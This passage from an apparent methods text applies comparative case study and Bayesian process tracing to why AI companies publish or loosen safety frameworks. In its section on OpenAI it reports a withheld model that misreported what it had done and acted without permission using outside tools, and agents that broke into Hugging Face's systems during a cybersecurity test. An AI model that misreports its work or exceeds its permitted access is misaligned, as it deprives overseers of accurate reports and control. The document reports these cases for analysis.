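| Response to the EU code of practice in 2025 | Refused to sign | Signed |
| Published a full framework by mid-2026 | Yes | No |

The pair does show that releasing open weights does not by itself stop a company from publishing a framework, since Meta did both. This matters because Mistral has used openness to defend its safety record. It told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises open models, whose users can build in whatever safety controls they need. Openness might still matter in combination with something else, such as a small budget.

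The other four conditions all differ between the companies, so any one of them, or any combination, could explain the outcome. That makes $2^4-1=15$ possible explanations, not counting conditions missing from the table, such as what the companies' leaders believe. The Future of Life Institute faults Mistral's leadership for consistently playing down the most severe risks. But it gave both companies an F for their work on existential safety, so the leaders' beliefs may differ less than the companies' safety documents do.

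Adding more companies narrows the list of possible explanations. Naver and G42 published frameworks although they are not American and did not sign the White House commitments, so neither condition is necessary. Magic, a small start-up, also published one, so an income like Meta's is not necessary either. Inflection is American and signed both the White House and Seoul commitments but published nothing, so these conditions are not sufficient even together. Inflection is an awkward counterexample, though, because Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit, and a company that has largely stopped building frontier models has little reason to write a policy for them.

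Companies that sign the EU code and have models posing systemic risk must show their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, so Mistral could have a framework that outsiders can't see. In that case, the outcome to explain would be why Mistral did not publish its framework, rather than why it did not write one.

### Four companies that loosened their pause pledges

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta suit a most-different design better. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, and Meta is a listed company whose founder holds most of the votes. If we accept the disputed judgement about Google DeepMind, all four loosened their pause pledges, so legal structure looks like a poor explanation for the change.

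Competition is the obvious thing the four have in common. But this comparison cannot test it, because no leading AI company is free of competitors. To test whether competition matters, we would have to compare two probabilities:

$$P(\text{retreat}\mid\text{strong competition})\quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{retreat}\mid\text{weak competition})$$

Four companies in the same race provide no information about the second. All four are also American or American-owned, signed the White House and Seoul commitments, and faced the same turn towards deregulation in Washington in 2025. The method of agreement gives no reason to choose competition over any of these other shared conditions as the explanation.

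Competition also existed when the companies made their pledges. A condition that was present both before and after a change can't explain the change on its own. To blame competition for the retreat, a researcher has to show that it intensified, or that the pledges became harder to keep.

A better test would measure competition on a scale, for example by how far a company's best model trails the leader's or how recently a rival has overtaken it. It would also include the seven other companies whose frameworks METR found to contain halting conditions: Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Nvidia makes most of its money selling chips to AI developers, and Naver's main market is South Korea, so both are less exposed to the race for the strongest general model.

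Even if Nvidia and Naver turned out to have kept their pledges, weaker competition might not be the reason. Their models are also less likely to approach the danger thresholds, so their pledges are easy to keep. The companies under the most competitive pressure tend to be those whose models are nearest the thresholds. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could look for a company that faces strong competition but has harmless models, and xAI's smaller rivals might qualify. A company with dangerous models and little competition would also work, but there may not be one.

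### OpenAI before and after

Comparing a company with its own past avoids many of the differences between companies. OpenAI is a useful example because it has both strengthened and loosened its safety commitments. It loosened its framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and rely instead on its terms of service and monitoring. The same revision added the clause that makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on its competitors.

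In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve security and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer, restarting a big one on 28 August, and delayed parts of the development and release of its next flagship model, Astra. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance, a capability level its framework calls "Critical".

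In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported the decision on 28 September in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

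OpenAI did not release this model, so competition does not always make leading companies release their strongest models. Someone who thinks competition explains most of what AI companies do can still defend a weaker claim, for at least three reasons.

OpenAI may have given up little by cancelling the GPT-6.1 Astra upgrade, because it still had a new flagship to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

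The decision may also have made commercial sense. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, so a company competing on reliability could shelve such a model without caring about catastrophic risk. A model that was excellent for customers but dangerous in the hands of terrorists would be a much better test, because the company would have a commercial reason to release it and a safety reason to withhold it.

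OpenAI cancelled a product but did not stop developing models. Zeff reports that the company moved on to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

The training pause is harder to explain away, because rivals can catch up while a company's training is stopped. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a statement OpenAI published that November, reports that the company described pausing as a competitive disadvantage. The statement also argued that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, and proposed rules for all developers. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the pause as a sacrifice, and nobody outside the company has measured the pause's effect on its competitive position. Still, the two-week pause is some evidence that an alarming incident can outweigh competition for a while.

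OpenAI's written commitments and its conduct also moved in opposite directions. By July 2026 reviewers had judged that OpenAI had weakened its pause pledge, and within weeks it paused. A study would have to code both frameworks and conduct to record both the weakened pledge and the pause. A company may be willing to pause when it thinks it should, but not want to be bound to do so.

Several things could have caused the change between 2025 and 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. But California's SB 53 and the EU's enforcement powers had also taken effect, and in September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development, as the Milwaukee Sun reports. OpenAI had also changed its legal structure in October 2025, so the company itself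 did not stay entirely the same.

A researcher can deal with some of this by adding a rival that did not have the incident, and subtracting the rival's change over the same months:

$$(\text{OpenAI}_{\text{after}}-\text{OpenAI}_{\text{before}})-(\text{rival}_{\text{after}}-\text{rival}_{\text{before}})$$

Comparing how much a company changed after an incident with how much a rival changed over the same period removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a new law. The comparison assumes that the two would have changed by the same amount without the incident. It also requires a rival that the incident did not affect, which is hard to find because every leading developer heard about it.

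### Choosing which cases to study

A few cases chosen at random can be badly unrepresentative, even though such samples are right on average. Seawright and Gerring simulated this by drawing 500 random samples from a population with an average score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample averages had a standard deviation of 0.009 around the true value when each sample had 1,000 cases, and 0.128 when each had five. If we randomly drew three of the twelve companies with frameworks, we would have about a one-in-four chance of getting none of the four that the reviewers found retreating.

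Researchers therefore choose cases for a purpose. To do so they need a provisional theory, because a case is typical or surprising only relative to what they expected. One such theory is that signing the safety commitments in Seoul led companies to publish frameworks.

Naver would be a typical case because it had no framework before it signed and published one afterward. Researchers can use a typical case to check whether the proposed mechanism operated, here by finding out whether anyone at Naver started drafting a framework because of the summit.

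Mistral would be a deviant case, since it signed and did not publish. Deviant cases help us find causes missing from the theory. If Mistral had no safety staff to write a framework, we could add staffing to the theory and check it against the other companies. Mistral would then no longer be deviant. Seawright and Gerring stress checking the new explanation against other cases, because one made up for a single odd case may not apply to any others.

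Diverse cases cover the whole range of a condition or outcome. To study retreat from safety commitments, a researcher could compare one company that kept its pledge, one that weakened it and one that abandoned it. Such a sample is perhaps as representative of the whole population as one this small can be, although it doesn't show how common each type is.

A pathway case is one in which the suspected cause was present and other plausible causes were absent or weak, which makes the mechanism easier to see. Weller and Barnes's *Finding Pathways* discusses how to choose cases when searching for the mechanism behind a known correlation. Naver is a better pathway case than Microsoft for studying the Seoul summit's effect, because Microsoft had already made commitments at the White House. Naver is still an imperfect case because it could also read Anthropic's policy, which may also have influenced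 it.

Some cases matter because a theory ought to succeed or fail there, and Levy discusses these in *Case Studies* as most-likely and least-likely cases. Failure in a most-likely case is strong evidence against a theory. GPT-6.1 Astra looks at first like a most-likely case for the competition theory, since OpenAI was in a close race and had made provision for competitors in its framework. But if OpenAI lost little by cancelling the release, competition was less likely to prevail, and the theory's failure there is weaker evidence against it.

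### Studying only the companies that adopted

Finding what the companies that published safety frameworks have in common is not enough to explain why they published them, because companies that didn't may share the same traits. The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained this problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had looked at fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that their governments repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes looked at developing countries more widely, she found that the slow-growing ones repressed unions about as much.

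Of the twelve companies with frameworks, eight had signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. That two-thirds share is weak evidence that the pledge led companies to adopt frameworks until we know how many of the companies without frameworks had also signed. Suppose that six of the eight Seoul signatories without frameworks had signed at the White House. Then 8 of 14 White House signatories would have published a framework (57%), compared with 4 of 6 non-signatories (67%), and the pledge would appear not to have helped.

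In fact only two of those eight, IBM and Inflection, had signed:

| Seoul signatories | Published a framework | Did not | Share that published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at the White House | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Did not sign there | 4 | 6 | 40% |

So there is an association, though if signing made no difference, chance alone would produce one at least this strong about one time in twelve. The association also may not be causal, because the White House invited prominent American developers, which might have published frameworks without signing.

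The association also depends on which companies we count. Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed at the White House but not in Seoul, and none of them is among METR's twelve. If we add these six, the share of White House signatories with a framework falls from 80% to 50%, and most of the gap disappears. James Mahoney and Gary Goertz proposed in *The Possibility Principle* (2004) that a case without the outcome is informative only if the outcome could have occurred there. Salesforce was probably never going to write a policy on pausing the training of frontier models, so we learn little from including it. Apple is harder to classify. A researcher should settle the list before looking at the results.

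Choosing cases by their outcome is sometimes justified. Seawright and Gerring defend studying an extreme case to find ideas, as long as the researcher keeps ordinary cases in mind. They also accept it as a way to refute a universal claim. For example, Anthropic's early framework is enough to refute the claim that no company publishes a safety framework without first signing the commitments in Seoul.

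### Lieberson's objection

In *Small N's and big conclusions*, the sociologist Stanley Lieberson (1991) argued that Mill's methods are normally unsuitable for small samples because they assume that causes work with certainty, the data contain no errors, the outcome has only one cause, and causes do not interact. Few social processes meet any of these assumptions.

Lieberson illustrated the problem with traffic accidents. Two drunk drivers each run a red light, and neither is speeding. One crashes into a car entering from the right, while the other meets no car and doesn't crash. The cases differ only in the presence of that car, so by the method of difference it caused the accident. The method rules out drunkenness and running the red light because both drivers share them, just as it rules out the harmless fact that neither was speeding.

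The same thing could happen with pause pledges. Suppose two companies face equally fierce competition, but only one has a model near a danger threshold, and only that company drops its pledge. Someone using the method of difference would conclude that the dangerous model was the cause and competition was irrelevant, even though the company might have kept its pledge if it had faced no rivals.

Jukka Savolainen replied to each of the four criticisms in *The Rationality of Drawing Big Conclusions Based on Small Samples* (1994), a defence of Mill's methods. The defence is strongest if we use the methods only to eliminate explanations that claim to hold without exception. Mistral's case refutes the claim that signing in Seoul is sufficient for publishing a framework, even if publishing has more than one cause. A researcher can also handle interaction between causes by treating "fierce competition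 and a dangerous model" as a single condition. But this requires many cases, because five yes-or-no conditions have 32 combinations.

Chance is harder to deal with. GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", so with slightly better test results OpenAI might have released it under the same competitive conditions. If the claim is only that competition makes a release more likely, one cancelled release is weak evidence against it and does not refute it. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, found this distinction decisive in a dispute about Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which used Mill's methods to explain revolutions partly by foreign threats. Geddes had collected Latin American cases that did not fit this explanation. They refute Skocpol if the claim is that foreign threats always cause revolutions, but Sekhon argues that they support the claim that threats make revolutions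 more likely, because revolutions were more frequent where there had been a threat.

Measurement error may be the most damaging part of the objection when the cases are AI companies, because coders often disagree about their commitments. A comparison of two companies on five conditions and one outcome contains twelve scores. If each score has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twelve are right is $0.95^{12}$, or 54%. Not every error would change the conclusion, but one wrong score can reverse the result of a paired comparison, whereas it rarely matters in a large sample.

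Equifinality, where different paths lead to the same outcome, is also a problem. *Selecting Cases for Comparative Sequential Analysis* shows how to adapt Mill's designs to processes whose steps come in a particular order or at a particular pace, but it excludes equifinal processes, and the adoption of safety frameworks is probably one of these.

Dan Slater and Daniel Ziblatt defended comparison on other grounds in *The Enduring Indispensability of the Controlled Comparison* (2013). As Seawright reports, they showed that scholars routinely use comparison to extend an explanation beyond the case it came from, and favour explanations that use general terms and also fit cases outside the original sample. Seawright answers that whether an explanation of one case is correct does not depend on whether it fits others. On this view, researchers should establish causes inside each case, then compare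 cases to learn how common a cause is and why its effect varies.

Seawright's division of labour seems right for AI companies. A pairing can rule out claims that something always or never happens, but it can't show that competition made Anthropic drop its pledge. If evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI showed that both companies felt the same pressure, comparing them could help explain why Anthropic rewrote its pledge in February 2026 while OpenAI stopped some of its training a few months later.

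## Process tracing: weighing evidence from inside one case

On 18 December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, three months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic. But the British government had also asked leading AI companies for their safety policies ahead of its AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and that request could have led OpenAI to write a framework even if Anthropic had published nothing.

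Comparing OpenAI with other companies gives no reason to prefer either the request or Anthropic's policy as the explanation for OpenAI's framework. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft received the same request and could read the same policy, yet none of them published a framework with danger thresholds in 2023. So the two influences together were not enough to make a company publish that quickly.

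A researcher using process tracing to choose between rival explanations states each one, describes how it would have worked, and works out what evidence it should have left. The researcher then searches for that evidence and weighs both what turns up and what doesn't.

### Stating the rivals

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advise researchers to compare an explanation with specific rival explanations instead of with the claim that it is false. In their example, police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is weak evidence against A if the only other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it, but strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger to A. The claim "A did not do it" covers both possibilities, so nobody can work out how probable the glove would be if that claim were true.

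"OpenAI did not copy Anthropic" is vague in the same way. We can make the rival explanations precise by saying what would have happened without each influence. The Anthropic explanation is that OpenAI would have published a framework by the end of 2023 without the British request, but not without Anthropic's policy. The British explanation is the reverse.

The British request might also be a common cause that prompted both Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework, even if neither influenced the other. The dates could rule this out, since a letter that reached Anthropic after 19 September cannot have prompted a policy published that day. Even then, the request could explain OpenAI's framework.

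A third candidate is OpenAI's leadership crisis. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November and took him back within days, so by December the company had a reason to look responsible. But the crisis cannot explain why OpenAI decided to write a framework, because OpenAI had already announced on 26 October, in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, that a new team would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which seems to have become the framework. The crisis might explain when OpenAI published the framework, or why the framework lets the board overrule management.

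### From mechanisms to traces

The claim "Peer pressure made OpenAI adopt a framework" is hard to test because it is unclear what to look for. It is more useful to state the claim as a chain of steps in which particular people or organisations do particular things, each step causing the next. The methodologists Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen recommend this form, which Wang (2026) describes in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*.

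If OpenAI imitated Anthropic, the chain begins with staff reading Anthropic's policy. On the British explanation, it begins with a letter to the staff who deal with governments, who realise that OpenAI has no policy on dangerous capabilities to submit. The two chains should leave different traces:

| Evidence | If Anthropic's policy was decisive | If the British request was decisive |
|---|---|---|
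| Start of work on the framework | Soon after 19 September, whether or not the letter had arrived | Soon after the letter arrived |
| People who proposed it | Researchers or managers who had read Anthropic's policy | Staff who dealt with the British government |
| Reasons in internal messages | How OpenAI compared with Anthropic | What OpenAI would submit to the summit |
| Early drafts | Structure or wording from Anthropic | Headings that follow the British government's questions |

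Even finding every step would not show that each one caused the next. In an example Wang takes from the philosopher Rosa Runhardt, a study of the Second Chechen War had established that foreign fighters arrived, that schools and training camps then appeared, and that the rebels turned to tactics such as suicide bombing. Runhardt objected that the rebels might have adopted these tactics without the camps. She proposes looking at similar conflicts without foreign fighters. OpenAI's case has no such comparison, because every AI company could read Anthropic's policy.

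Wang's partial solution is to look at the details of the outcome, since different causes tend to produce the same kind of outcome with different features. Teachers catch copying this way, because two pupils working independently can both get the right answer but are unlikely to make the same odd mistake.

Some features of OpenAI's 2023 framework suggest that it was not copied from Anthropic's policy. Anthropic gave each model a single safety level, while OpenAI scored models separately on cybersecurity, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, on persuasion, and on autonomy. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for persuasion. Both documents set danger thresholds in advance and call for stopping if safeguards are not ready. But the British government recommended the same approach under the heading "responsible capability scaling" in a paper it published just before the summit,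 so OpenAI could have got the idea from either source. British officials may have taken it from Anthropic, or from ARC Evals, the testing group that had advised Anthropic.

### What a model of competition predicts

Researchers can also use theory to work out which traces to expect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a formal model of firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of developing AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every firm, including those that lost the race.

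In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the harm a firm expects from AGI outweighs the value of achieving it, but firms keep racing. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that firms continue because the others are racing anyway and a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

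The relevant prediction is that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors will slow down too. Anthropic's policy could therefore have influenced OpenAI through more than imitation, which requires only that OpenAI write a similar document. OpenAI may have responded strategically, expecting Anthropic to be slower and so seeing less need to move fast itself. Evidence of this would be internal forecasts with later dates for Anthropic's models, followed by a shift of staff or computing power from product development to safety.

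In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling future superhuman AI. Anthropic published its policy two months later, so OpenAI's promise cannot have been a response to it.

Evidence that OpenAI did not slow down would not refute the model, because the prediction holds only for credible commitments, and Anthropic could rewrite its policy at any time. A researcher has to decide how credible the policy was before examining what OpenAI did, or the model will be compatible with any outcome.

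Other models make different predictions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a race between three companies, calibrated to a hypothetical scenario. The companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human experts, and a common rule would lengthen this to 69 months. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but by less, and how they respond depends on how the prize for winning is structured. On this model, we would expect at most a modest response from OpenAI, even to a binding commitment.

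Models can also disagree about the direction of an effect. Polborn (2025) modelled players who compete by doing something unsafe that destroys them all if it passes an unknown threshold, and found that adding players makes the competition less reckless. A researcher who looks at the evidence before choosing a model could probably find one that fits.

The 2026 model could also explain why AI companies ask for regulation, since rules for everyone reduce the pressure on each firm to neglect safety. That may be why Anthropic wanted all frontier developers to adopt similar policies, but a company that simply cared about safety would want this too.

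### The four tests

Evidence can be strong because finding it would do a lot to confirm an explanation, or because failing to find it would do a lot to rule the explanation out. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) uses this distinction to sort evidence into four tests that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera had named.

A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain viable. For Anthropic's policy to have caused OpenAI's framework, someone at OpenAI must have known about the policy before the company decided to write its own. If minutes showed that OpenAI decided in August 2023, the Anthropic explanation would fail, unless OpenAI had already seen a draft. Passing the test would support the explanation only slightly, since people at OpenAI would have heard of Anthropic's policy by October whether or not they copied it. According to Collier's table, passing a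 hoop test also somewhat weakens rival explanations, and failing one somewhat strengthens them.

A smoking-gun test is informative mainly when the explanation passes it. Suppose an OpenAI manager wrote to colleagues in late September that the company needed a framework because Anthropic now had one. This message would strongly confirm the Anthropic explanation and substantially weaken its rivals. Failing to find such a message would weaken the explanation only slightly, because managers often discuss these things without writing them down.

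A straw-in-the-wind test shifts our confidence in a hypothesis slightly, whether the hypothesis passes or fails. For example, OpenAI told the British government in October that it had avoided the name "responsible scaling policy" because capabilities can jump without an increase in scale. Someone at OpenAI was evidently thinking about Anthropic's approach. But the government had asked about "responsible capability scaling", and ARC Evals had published its own description of responsible scaling policies in September, so OpenAI had other reasons to explain its choice of name.

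A doubly decisive test confirms an explanation that passes it and eliminates one that fails. A full and candid record of the meetings at which OpenAI decided to write the framework might allow such a test. Such evidence is rare, so researchers usually have to combine several weaker tests.

Collier warns against treating the categories rigidly, because the same evidence can belong to different tests depending on what we assume. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", which Collier uses for teaching, one suspect in a savage killing is timid. If no timid man could have struck the blow, he fails a hoop test and is innocent. If a timid man is merely unlikely to have struck it, his timidity is only straw-in-the-wind evidence and he remains a suspect.

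### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule replaces the four categories with a continuous measure. Let $H_A$ be the Anthropic explanation, $H_U$ the British one and $E$ a piece of evidence. In the odds form that Fairfield and Charman use, with the background knowledge left implicit, the rule is:

$$\frac{P(H_A\mid E)}{P(H_U\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_A)}{P(H_U)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_A)}{P(E\mid H_U)}$$

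The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, or how plausible the two explanations were relative to each other before we saw the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as probable the evidence is under one explanation as under the other. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds. If we start at even odds and find evidence that is four times as probable under the Anthropic explanation, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

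Missing evidence has its own likelihood ratio. If a trace has probability $q_A$ under the Anthropic explanation and $q_U$ under the British one, the ratio is $q_A/q_U$ when we find it and $(1-q_A)/(1-q_U)$ when we search and do not find it. The table illustrates each test of the Anthropic explanation, starting from a 50% probability that the explanation is correct.

| Test | $q_A$ | $q_U$ | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing | Probability if found | Probability if missing |
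|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.53 | 91% | 34% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

A ratio of 1 leaves our beliefs unchanged. In a hoop test, only the ratio for not finding the evidence is far from 1. In a smoking-gun test, only the ratio for finding it is far from 1. Both ratios are far from 1 in a doubly decisive test and close to 1 in a straw-in-the-wind test. No natural boundary separates the four types, so Fairfield and Charman consider the classification unnecessary.

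The ratios also show that hoop tests differ in difficulty. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, points out that passing a hard one gives real support. Mahoney's example is the claim that women have high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If so, women there should have high rates of literacy and survival, and they do. Such rates were unusual for a poor Indian state, so Kerala was unlikely to pass the test unless the claim was true. In the table, if we cut $q_U$ for the hoop test from 0.50 to 0.10, finding the evidence raises the probability to 90% instead of 66%. Mahoney also notes that if smoking-gun evidence is usually easy to find when the explanation is true, its absence counts heavily against the explanation.

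For a company, though, we have to allow for how little outsiders can see. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a revealing message exists if the Anthropic explanation is true, but only a 2% chance that an outsider would see it. The chance of finding it is then 1%, and not finding it has a likelihood ratio of about 0.99, which is almost no evidence against the explanation. A search of OpenAI's own email would be much more informative. Some access of this kind is possible, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has already made some of the company's early emails public.

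### What the public record shows

Four pieces of public evidence bear on whether the Anthropic or the British explanation is right. Nobody has estimated likelihood ratios for them, so the table gives low, middle and high values that a reasonable person might choose for each. Values below 1 favour the British explanation.

| Evidence | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announced the planned policy on 26 October, in connection with the summit | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
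| OpenAI explained why it was not calling it a "responsible scaling policy" | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| The framework appeared more than six weeks after the summit | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| The framework scored kinds of risk separately, unlike Anthropic's policy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| All four together | 0.125 | 0.78 | 4.8 |

OpenAI's October announcement came five weeks after Anthropic's policy, which is consistent with imitation, but the approaching summit explains the date better, so the timing lowers the probability of imitation. The December publication raises it slightly, because a company trying only to satisfy the government's request for something before the summit might have stopped at its October submission. But OpenAI had already announced a policy and would have been embarrassed not to produce one.

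With even prior odds, the probability of the Anthropic explanation is 44% using the middle values, 11% using the low values and 83% using the high values. If we also vary the prior between 25% and 75%, the probability ranges from 4% to 94%, so the public record does not settle whether the explanation is correct.

Finding the manager's message about Anthropic could change this. If we judged the message 50 times as probable if the Anthropic explanation is true as if it is false, the middle estimate would rise from 44% to about 97%. Even someone who started with a 25% prior and chose all the low values would end up at 68%. Fairfield and Charman note that strong evidence can bring people closer to agreement even when they started far apart.

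Researchers can multiply the ratios only if they account for the earlier evidence when estimating each one. OpenAI's announcement and its explanation of the name both come from its preparations for the summit. If the announcement made the explanation more likely, we learn less from the explanation than we would if we had seen it alone. A researcher who counted ten press articles about the same announcement as separate evidence would become much too confident.

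### When both explanations are true

The calculation assumes that only one of the two explanations can be right. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that such mutually exclusive explanations are extremely rare in social science, although existing guides to process tracing explicitly covered only them. Zaks adds three other possible relations between explanations and shows how the relation affects what the evidence means. Zaks applies this to the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France came close to war over a fort in Sudan. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz had already studied the crisis in a well-known piece of process tracing. Zaks found that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions without assuming that the explanations were mutually exclusive.

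Anthropic's policy and the British request could both have influenced OpenAI, in several ways. Perhaps OpenAI's researchers wanted a framework because of Anthropic's policy, and managers gave them time to write it because of the summit. Perhaps either would have been enough on its own. Or Anthropic's policy may have shaped what the British government asked for, and so influenced OpenAI indirectly. In that case, proof that OpenAI was responding to the British request would not be evidence against Anthropic's influence.

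Fairfield and Charman deal with compatible explanations by turning them into a longer list of exclusive ones. In their example, presidents were elected to protect domestic industry and then opened their markets. The presidents may have been trying to serve voters, to enrich themselves, or both, so Fairfield and Charman list five possibilities, from almost entirely the first motive to almost entirely the second. They admit that the line between "predominantly" and "mostly" is hard to draw exactly.

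For OpenAI, we can avoid that difficulty by asking whether it would have published by the end of 2023 without Anthropic's policy, and whether it would have published by then without the British request. The answers give four possibilities, exactly one of which must be true:

- Only Anthropic's policy was needed.
- Only the British request was needed.
- Both were needed.
- Neither was needed, because OpenAI would have published anyway or because either influence was enough.

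Leaving out the joint possibilities can make informative evidence look uninformative. Imagine an internal message saying that the British want a policy from the company and that Anthropic already has one. Suppose the message has a probability of 40% if both influences were needed and 5% under each of the other three possibilities. If we compare only the Anthropic and British explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the message doesn't help us choose between them. If we compare all four possibilities and start by treating them as equally probable, the message raises the probability that both influences were needed from 25% to 73%.

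### Are the probabilities invented?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows whether the right figure is 5% or 15%. Medical researchers can count how often a test is positive in sick and healthy patients, but there is no population of companies like OpenAI in which to count how often managers mention Anthropic.

Fairfield and Charman accept much of this. They defend a "logical" view of probability, on which people with the same information ought to assign the same probabilities, but they present it as an ideal. They concede that in practice, putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", which can limit the usefulness of explicit calculation when the evidence is complex. They still think the calculation is worth doing, because it trains researchers' intuition and shows exactly where two people disagree. They tried it on Fairfield's earlier study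 of how Latin American governments tax the rich, replacing the named tests in its appendix with likelihood ratios.

Researchers who refuse to write down numbers still have to make the same judgements. In *A Seminal Achievement* (2022), Bennett quotes the political scientist Macartan Humphreys as saying that Bayesian analysis exposes judgements case researchers were already making. Someone who writes that the October announcement "strongly suggests" a British influence has implicitly decided that the announcement would have been unlikely without that influence.

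However, making a judgement explicit does not make it a good one. Zaks argued in a later article, *Updating Bayesian(s)*, that Bayesian process tracing as scholars then practised it introduced more bias than it removed. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply by Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, defends the method on several points, including exclusive hypotheses and comparisons of more than two explanations.

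Sensitivity analysis answers part of the complaint. The researcher repeats the calculation with different priors and likelihood ratios and reports which conclusions survive, as we did for OpenAI. If the answer had stayed above 80% throughout, it would hardly matter that the individual numbers were guesses. It ranged from 4% to 94%, so these four facts don't justify confidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic, or that it didn't. The analysis also shows where better evidence would help most. The October announcement has the widest range of values in the table, and knowing when OpenAI began work on its policy would narrow it.

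But choosing the range of values is also a judgement, and a researcher who wants a firm conclusion can choose a narrow range. Sensitivity analysis also cannot reveal an explanation that nobody listed. If ARC Evals had persuaded both companies, varying the numbers for Anthropic and the British government would not show it. Fairfield and Charman require a researcher who thinks of a new explanation to assign new priors to the whole list and start again.

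For a study of an AI company, it seems sensible to give ratios for the few documents that most affect the conclusion and to describe the rest in words. Readers can then replace those ratios with their own.

### Deriving the tests from a causal model

In *Mixing Methods* (2015), Humphreys and Alan Jacobs constrain the numbers in another way, by classifying each case according to what would happen with and without a suspected cause. Using terms borrowed from medicine, they call a case "beneficial" if the cause produces the outcome, "destined" if the outcome would occur either way, "adverse" if the cause prevents the outcome, and "chronic" if the outcome would not occur either way. OpenAI was exposed to Anthropic's policy and published a framework, so its case must be either beneficial or destined, and evidence from inside the company is useful only if it helps to tell those two apart. Their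 model combines such evidence with data on whether the cause and outcome occur together across many cases.

Fairfield and Charman consider this needlessly complicated for explaining one case. They prefer to compare the explanations directly, because a company's type cannot be observed and gives no information about how a cause worked.

In their later book, *Integrated Inferences* (2023), Humphreys and Jacobs begin with a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The researcher states beliefs about the arrows, and those beliefs determine the value of each clue. Suppose Anthropic's policy could have affected OpenAI's framework only by prompting a proposal from OpenAI's researchers, so that the diagram has a single path from the policy to the proposal to the framework. If there was no proposal, Anthropic's policy had no effect, so looking for the proposal is a hoop test. If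 we add a second path through the British government, the absence of a proposal no longer rules out Anthropic's influence. The researcher would also need to know what British officials had read before they wrote to OpenAI.

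## A worked case: why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in 2026

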